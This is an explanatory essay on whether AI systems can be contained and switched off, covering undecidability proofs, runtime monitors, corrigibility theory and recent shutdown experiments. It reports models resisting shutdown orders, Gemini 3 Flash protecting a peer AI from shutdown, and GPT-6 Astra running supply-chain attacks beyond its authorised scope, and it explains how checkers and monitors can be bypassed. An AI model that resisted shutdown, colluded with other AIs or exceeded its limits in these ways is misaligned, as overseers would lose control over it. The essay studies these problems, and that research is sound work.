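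The halting problem is to find one checker that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program would stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

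Questions like this are undecidable, meaning no single procedure can answer them correctly for every case in finite time. Many individual cases, such as the countdown, are still easy to decide.

Turing's proof concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory, now called a Turing machine. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary computers are universal in this sense.

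### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input. For a superintelligence, D might be the state of the whole world. The checker returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. They leave open how it would recognise harm, because they want to show that it could not exist even if that problem were solved.

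The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then carries out a command that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful command only if T stops.
4. Harm would therefore return "true" for HaltHarm if T stops, and "false" if T runs forever.
5. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nobody can, so Harm cannot exist.

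If T is the search for the even number, HaltHarm is dangerous only if such a number exists. To decide whether to let this two-line program run, a perfect checker would have to answer a question that mathematicians have been unable to answer for nearly three centuries.

The last step extends the result about harm to containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A program that blocked every harmful run and no others would be a perfect harm-checker, so it cannot exist either. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can imitate every Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine could run, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm solves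 every instance of the problem.

The proof does not assume that T is intelligent, so the theorem applies equally to a program from the 1960s or a telephone app. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this. They write that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because of what such a system could do and how hard that would be to foresee, but the theorem gives it no further support.

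Alfonseca and colleagues also use a more general result, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem shows that if some programs' behaviour has a property and other programs' behaviour lacks it, no procedure can determine in every case whether a program has that property. They infer that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. But the theorem applies only to what a program computes. Questions about how a system is built, such as how long its code is or whether its computer has a network connection, can be easy to answer.

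### What the theorem leaves possible

The journal article attracted wide press coverage. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much broader claim than the theorem supports. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge soon objected.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Researchers have also proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

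A checker can also refuse everything it cannot prove safe. Given HaltHarm, it would find the harmful command in the code and refuse to run the program. If T runs forever, the program would have done no harm, so the refusal is a mistake, but it hurts nobody. A checker only has to avoid wrong permissions to be safe, though a perfect one must avoid wrong refusals as well.

In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that, at best, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. Under the theorem, all of those errors could be harmless programs wrongly refused, with no harmful program let through.

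Another option is to stop the program after a fixed time. Whether a program issues a harmful command within its first million steps is decidable, because a checker can run those steps in isolation and see whether it does. But the isolated run has to reproduce how the world would respond, and no simulation does that exactly. A program's effects can also outlast it, as the keys and code left behind by OpenAI's agents did.

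A box that lets nothing out can contain any program, with no need for a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and note that complete isolation would give up the benefits of having a superintelligence. Their definition of containment requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless, so it excludes complete isolation. They have therefore shown that no checker can contain every program without sometimes stopping one that would have done no harm.

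CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. CSER uses the same remark to argue that although a person could in principle work through any program, people choose what to do for reasons, and nobody would call them unpredictable in principle.

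CSER is right that a system able to run every program will not necessarily run any program it encounters. But the assumption is less far-fetched for AI agents than it may have seemed in 2021, because many agents already write and run programs. Apart from memory limits, they can do what a universal machine does. Their operators could remove this ability, but the agents could then no longer do much of the work they are meant for.

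### What a monitor can enforce

A permission gate checks each action just before it happens, so it does not have to predict a program's whole run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor checks each step a program is about to take, keeps a record of the earlier steps and can stop the program. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

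Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. A safety property has the form "this never happens", and any breach occurs at a definite point in a run. The result follows from the limits on what the monitor can observe. It must judge each run on its own, reject a run that breaches the rule even if a later step might correct the breach, and reach its decision after a finite number of steps.

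| Rule | When a breach shows | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay out more than 10,000 euros a day | At the payment that takes the total over the limit | Yes |
| Never send a message after reading a file | At the message | Yes |
| Deliver within three minutes of a request | When the three minutes run out | No, because it cannot stop the clock |
| Deliver at some point after a request | Never, since delivery may still come | No |
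| Never let a secret influence a message | Not within a single run | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

The rule about secrets fails because, to check whether a secret influenced a message, the monitor would have to compare that message with the one the program would have sent if the secret had been different. An operator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program has read the secret, but this also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

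The deadline is unenforceable for a different reason, which Schneider himself noted. It is a safety property, but the monitor cannot prevent the breach. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues added this limit to the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can ban logins for three minutes after a failure because it can block a login, but it cannot make a delivery arrive on time. Basin and colleagues also describe more powerful monitors that can insert or suppress actions. Such a monitor could file an overdue report on a large payment itself, which a gate that only allows or refuses actions cannot do.

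*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that no monitor can enforce some of the rules that Schneider's first analysis admitted, because the monitor must also be able to compute whether the next step would break the rule. One example is the rule "never start a program that will eventually do harm". The breach happens at a definite time, when the program starts, but to detect it the monitor would need the perfect harm-checker that Alfonseca and colleagues proved impossible. Their theorem therefore limits a monitor whenever a rule requires it to predict.

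Enforcing the daily payment limit requires only a running total, not a prediction, and the calculation is the same for a superintelligence. The limit holds as long as every payment goes through the monitor and the agent cannot alter it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to perform the same action, some of them well hidden, and that the rule has to cover them all. For example, an agent might sign a contract to pay next month or give away a password worth 50,000 euros. Even a flawless limit allows payments of up to 3.65 million euros a year.

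"Never harm anyone" also has the form of a safety property, but the harm is usually not one of the steps a monitor observes. Suppose an agent emails a pharmacist the wrong dose and the pharmacist dispenses it the next day. The monitor observes only the email. It may be able to detect the patient's illness later, but by then it can't block anything. Operators therefore have to replace the rule against harm with rules about actions, such as requiring a doctor to approve any message that mentions a dose. That rule would delay many harmless emails and miss a harmful one that described the dose indirectly.

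### Machines built to halt

If nobody can check every program, developers could limit themselves to building programs they can check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes assembling AI systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. The first property to guarantee under this proposal is that the system always stops.

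A typical neural network is guaranteed to halt each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. An agent may not be, because it runs a model in a loop that can continue until the model signals that the task is finished. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

Because the system always produces an output, a second program, called a judge, can examine it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the judge has already approved. The judge has therefore approved every output that leaves the system, even though nobody predicted what the model would do.

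Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. It would have to capture human values well enough to recognise a bad output, which nobody knows how to do. They also stress that stopping makes questions about a system decidable but does not make the system safe, and that a decidable question may still take too long to answer.

A checker could in principle test a network on every possible input, but a 40-character message takes up 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems with around 2⁸⁰ cases to check. Even then, a million computers each checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 years.

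Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to show how quickly such checks become unmanageable. Among Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. The best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and when their article appeared, about 40 other five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, decades after the record machine was found. Mathematicians can settle particular sizes, but the work grows without limit as the machines get larger. But nobody has to run a program this hard to analyse, and a developer can choose one designed for checking.

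Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal whose reward falls over time, until stopping becomes the best choice. This is weaker than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the goal its designers specified. Whether a system has an incentive to accept being stopped is a separate question.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Melo and colleagues see their work as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. The Guaranteed Safe AI research programme develops this idea. It aims to give each system a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system stays safe in that model, or at least a calculated limit on the risk that it does not.

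This approach avoids the containment theorem because each proof concerns one system. Its weakness is that the proof covers a model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. A model of a hospital might include every machine and drug but leave out a nurse who shares her password. The statement of what is safe has the same problem as Melo and colleagues' judge.

Defenders can reply that a useful proof does not need to model everything. To limit the dose an insulin pump can deliver, engineers need a model of the pump and some facts about the human body, but no model of the economy. This is a good reply for narrow machines, but it is less helpful for a system that people want because it can act across the whole economy.

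Alfonseca and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software meets its requirements, works for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence useful against epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, so solving them does not require a system that runs arbitrary programs. Neither side has shown how much capability a provably safe system would have to give up, and the amount probably varies by task. A system that designs vaccines might need no power to act if people test its designs before using them.

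### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even a valid proof may not cover the next version of a system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes this point in reply to Melo and colleagues in a preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But he argues that a self-modifying AGI needs a guarantee covering every finite system it may become, and by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can certify every true statement about all finite structures.

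He then applies Rice's theorem to modification. Remaining safe after the next change is a property that some systems have and others lack, so no procedure can determine in every case whether a system has it. He argues that supervision by a second AGI would not help, because a supervisor able to audit the first would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that no longer change what they compute, which he classes as narrow AI.

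The conflict between safety and generality comes partly from Gumbau Mezquita's definitions. He counts a system as a genuine AGI only if it can modify itself without a fixed limit. An AI that matched people across most intellectual work would be an AGI in the usual sense even if its operators prevented it from changing its own code, or allowed only changes that came with a proof of safety. He discusses such restrictions, but treats each as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness.

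His argument does raise a practical problem. Developers replace their models often, and a proof about one version is no evidence about the next unless someone shows that the relevant properties carry over. A spending limit outside the model avoids this problem because it does not depend on which version is running.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also builds on Turing's work and on Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic can settle every arithmetical statement. It presents a proof that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in unpredictable ways. Even if this is true, the unpredictable behaviour need not include anything an operator wants to rule out. For example, a gate could still limit an agent's payments even if nobody can predict what the agent will write next.

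### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* that the failure to find a method of control is significant. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, yet nobody has published a rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence, even in principle.

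This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to build one, which seems fair given the stakes, but it does not show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that declaring a safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy writes that his paper shows the control problem to be unsolvable, but also that nobody currently knows its status with any confidence.

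Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for that case would also cover the easier ones and he expects people to have only one chance at it. He accepts that failure in the worst case would not show that the easier cases are unsolvable, and gives a program that plays noughts and crosses as an example of AI that people can fully verify and control. He thinks some control may be possible in other situations, but that partial control will usually be insufficient.

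He also doubts that people should want a machine that follows every order exactly, since orders can be ambiguous or contradict each other. This is a problem for any rule under which the latest human command always takes priority, but less so for an order to stop, which leaves little to interpret.

His most important claim is that AI can be made "safer" but never 100% safe, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake.

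### Bounded risk

Engineers in other fields don't offer 100% safety either. They try to make failures rare enough, and limit the damage when one occurs.

Suppose an AI system attempts 10,000 harmful actions a year and the checks on it miss one in a million. On average, one gets through every 100 years. If each action is a payment of 10,000 euros, the expected loss is 100 euros a year, which most companies would accept. But if each action could permanently end human control, the same checks would leave a 1% risk every year, or about 63% over a century.

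Yampolskiy is right that such a failure would be total, but better checks can still make it less likely. If the checks were 100 times better, the risk over a century would fall from 63% to about 1%. That is a large improvement, though many people would still refuse to accept a 1% risk.

The harder problem is knowing the failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails by testing many copies and recording failures in use. No such record exists for a superintelligence, and people might not recover from the first serious failure. Tests of a checker may also mislead, because they usually measure its error rate on examples that people chose, while a capable AI system might search for the harmful actions that the checker wrongly allows. If one harmful action in a million gets past the checker, a system that can try a million different ones will probably find it. Operators can make that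 search harder by stopping the system after a few refusals. A monitor can enforce this rule because it only has to count the refusals.

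## Whether an AI system will accept being switched off

External limits on an AI system are easier to enforce if the system has no reason to work against them. Many researchers expect capable systems to have such a reason, even if nobody gives them a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an argument by its co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches the robot off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. The same is true of robots with most other goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps.

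In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad objects that the argument needs more premises. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on may serve one goal but defeat another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument, arguing that a result about most possible goals reveals little about how a particular system will behave.

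Both objections are fair, but they are reassuring only if a system's goals are known. Developers cannot yet check those goals reliably, so they have reason to look for designs that accept shutdown even when the goals are wrong.

### The requirements for a corrigible system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such a system must also not deceive them, must repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and must preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. They studied a simple case, a system with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

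- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause a press.
- Any system it builds also obeys shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

It is hard to remove the incentive to prevent a press without creating an incentive to cause one. Suppose a system scores 100 points for finishing its task, and its operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By giving up 5 points of its task score, the system can change that chance to 10% or to 90%. Its average score then depends on the reward for shutting down:

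| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The system does best by resisting if its reward for being switched off is 20, but a reward of 200 makes it better to provoke the operators into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues proved that any trade-off of this kind has a reward low enough to make resistance the best choice and another high enough to make provocation the best choice.

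An AI system will leave its shutdown button alone if it values being shut down and continuing to run equally. This approach is called utility indifference. But the system would also have no reason to repair the button if it broke. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five of their requirements for accepting shutdown.

They also thought it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist and then rely on restraints to stop it. A permission gate is such a restraint if the agent has a reason to get around it. The warning is a good reason to look for corrigible designs, but nobody knows how to build a corrigible system yet, so operators still need the gate.

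### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason for a machine to keep its off switch working. They modelled the choice as a game in which the machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. The machine can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person either to allow it or to switch the machine off.

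Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. But a person who judges correctly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

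If p is the probability that the action is good, G the gain and L the loss, waiting for a person who is always right is worth pG. Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and switching off is worth nothing. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is therefore:

> advantage of waiting = the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L

The machine's expected gain from letting a rational person decide whether to switch it off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks its action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any spread of possible values.

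The advantage of waiting for a person's decision shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that its action is good. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −15 with probability 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.75, and waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth only slightly more, at 9.90. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 9.40, so the machine does better by bypassing the switch.

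| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 5.40 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.90 | 9.40 |

Deferring to a person is the better choice only while the machine is more likely to be wrong than the person, after allowing for what is at stake. In the 60% case, waiting is better as long as the person is right more than half the time. In the 99% case, waiting is worse once the person errs more than about 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

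If the possible loss in the 99% case were 1,000 instead of 15, acting at once would be worth −0.1, while waiting for the same fallible person would be worth about 8.9. A machine therefore has a strong reason to defer if it recognises a small chance of disaster and takes it seriously.

Later work supports the idea that a machine's acceptance of being switched off depends on its doubt about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a machine too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let that person switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person's reasoning is limited, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty is not always enough.

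In the game, careless review also removes the AI system's reason to ask for approval. If the purchasing manager approves every request unread, asking is worth the same as acting without approval, and worth less if it causes any delay.

### Faults in the machine's goals

The calculations above assume that the machine has the right goal and is unsure only about some details. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. The off-switch game belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) family of models.

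In Carey's version, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth +1. The machine's program has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A machine with the error counts the −50 as +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games, the machine has the error and the risky action is harmful. These games take 2.5 points off the person's average score, more than the gains from other games can make up.

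Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing if the machine decides whether to obey it. The faulty machine calculates that disobeying scores higher. No amount of uncertainty about the details corrects this, because the mistake is in how the machine turns what it learns into a score.

If the program instead forces the machine to obey, the person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the machine does something else. This earns 1 point in the 90% of games without a fault and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works.

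Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should depend on as little as possible. He would rather rely on one small part that engineers have verified than on all of the machine's beliefs and goals being correct. Anderson wanted a small reference monitor for a similar reason. Carey assumed the 10% error rate, but his objection holds at any rate above zero, and it seems decisive against using uncertainty as the only protection.

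### Thornley's theorems and indifference to the length of a run

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, showed in 2024 that the difficulty is not limited to particular rewards. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind his first theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
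- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between results it ranks equally.
- It plans by working back from what it expects to choose later.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether the button is pressed.

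Thorstad disputes the last assumption for cases where someone has asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it. The request is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. He accepts that AI systems will not always do what people want, but argues that this is far from showing that one would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

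His reply is persuasive if the system understands the request and gives it enough weight, but Carey's faulty machine draws the wrong conclusion from the same evidence.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations an agent never met in training. They describe settings in which most of the goals consistent with its training would favour staying on. They conclude that the agent will probably resist being switched off, but they assume that it is equally likely to have learned each of those goals. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible because current models apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that refuses to steal one kind of pet is unlikely to steal another.

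Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent can prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, so it gains nothing by delaying its shutdown. If training succeeds, the agent would meet the requirements that it neither prevent nor cause a press of the shutdown button, and nobody would have to set the shutdown reward exactly right.

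Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can lengthen the game by reaching a certain square. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for choosing each game length equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Under the proposal, agents earn less than they could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game. An indifferent agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5 coins. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the long game becomes more valuable, and he doubts that the evidence of danger yet justifies accepting that loss.

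This limitation may matter little to a company that decides for itself how long its agents run. A purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need the power to extend its own running time. It matters more for agents that people want to leave alone for months, because running longer can be part of doing the job well. It is also unknown whether a preference trained in grid games will hold in a much more capable system.

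### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposes giving obedience strict priority over an agent's task. The agent would have five separate goals, ranked in this order: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, be truthful, limit its side effects, and earn a bounded reward for its task. He weights them so that no possible gain on a lower goal can make up for a breach of a higher one.

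Nayebi proves that such an agent defers exactly as required in a single round of an off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. He also proves an upper limit on the probability of a breach over many rounds and for agents that create other agents. That limit depends on the agent having learned each goal accurately and planning nearly as well as possible.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise argues for goals that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and requires that blocking a shutdown order always be worse than complying.

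Ranking acceptance of shutdown strictly above the task removes the need to set the reward exactly right, because the task can never be worth enough to justify resistance. In a later workshop paper, Nayebi (2026) also presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole, since people who disagree about values can still agree that a system should stop when told to.

But the proof cannot show that a trained system has these five goals, and Carey's objection depends on this gap. If the system's learned version of "defer to people" contains a serious error, ranking that goal first gives the error priority too. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker has altered, whether it will ever break the rules. Like the containment theorem, this result relies on the halting problem.

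### The Palisade tests and the reply from Google DeepMind

None of these theorems shows how existing AI models behave. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirteen models by having each work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

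The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs, according to Thorstad. When the instructions told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions clarified that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and in 2% when they put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

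Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a conflicting account, in which stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Either way, Grok 4's resistance depended heavily on how the researchers gave the instruction.

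Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
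| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% covers only runs in which the model complied immediately. The researchers counted any other action as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the remaining 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. With the clearer instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

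The perfect scores are strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive, particularly since the threat of replacement made no difference. But even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3%. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, so it may have behaved differently from a model that took the threat as real. The researchers do not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

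A critic who replied to Google DeepMind's post and one of the post's defenders agree that the instruction worked. The critic argued that the models had still followed the reasoning that worries theorists, because the models treated staying on as useful for the task until an explicit order outweighed it. The critic added that operators cannot write an order against every harmful step that might help with a task. The defender answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is weaker evidence than a general tendency to stay on would be.

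Palisade similarly thinks the most likely cause is training that rewards models more for finishing tasks than for following instructions carefully. OpenAI later found a comparable fault in the training of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

These experiments are some of the best direct evidence that clearer boundaries help. Telling Gemini to comply worked much better than saying nothing, but 16% of runs still failed. The instruction that succeeded every time specified which order took priority and what the model had to do to obey it. Überlingen's pilots lacked a consistent rule about whose order took priority. But the researchers could resolve the conflict in their experiments only because they already knew about it.

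### Stop orders to the models of 2026

Newer models still sometimes resist shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other AI systems from shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a system it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials.

Google DeepMind researchers had found in other tests that sabotage almost disappeared when they removed language stressing the goal's importance from the prompts. They said business customers' prompts almost never contain such language. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the peer tests, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not contained it either. Unclear priorities may therefore explain the results of the maths tests better than those of the peer tests.

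A larger study found much lower rates for ordinary orders to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut the recordings off at various points and inserted one of six kinds of request to stop, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that another team had cancelled the task. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

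Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the share of responses that failed to comply was 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The rates varied widely by model. This table gives results for the benchmark with the most resistance, together with two tests that offered no signature check:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request, no signature check |
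|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The fake requests were in files or query results that the agents read while working, so stopping for them was a mistake. Outsiders can easily disable an agent that stops for anyone, but an agent that distrusts every unsigned message may ignore its own operator. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied with every request in the tests that offered a signature check. Operators therefore need to make their authority verifiable as well as state it clearly.

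Some models failed to stop even after confirming the signature; these cases made up 60.8% of failures in the developers' sessions. The most common explanation in the models' output in those sessions was that the task came first, at 25.8% of failures. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

The reason given for an order also mattered. One request told the agent to stop immediately because it had used 95% of its computing budget. In one run, Kimi K3 treated this as a deadline, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Orders that cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three sets, perhaps because they left nothing to finish.

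Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged above 0.94. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The low failure rate in those sessions is therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test, though the judges' estimates don't show what the tested models had recognised.

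The study measured how models responded after they received an order to stop, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as fully compliant. The researchers also blocked every command the models proposed, so they did not measure what a model that refused to stop would have done next.

Even a very low rate of noncompliance matters when many agents are running. If 0.3% of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform failed to comply with a stop order, about 90 would continue working. An operator can still end their processes without the model's cooperation, so a small failure rate is tolerable as long as that remains possible.

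### Acting beyond the authorised scope

An agent that stops when told can still do damage before anyone gives the order. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether OpenAI's models stayed within the limits of a simulated security exercise. The models could carry out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other organisations rely on, though these targets were outside the exercise.

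GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested Astra before its release with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, so customers should see far fewer attacks.

AISI then explicitly told Astra that it could act only on the local systems listed in its instructions. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Stating the boundary more clearly was less effective here than in Google DeepMind's shutdown test, where it worked completely.

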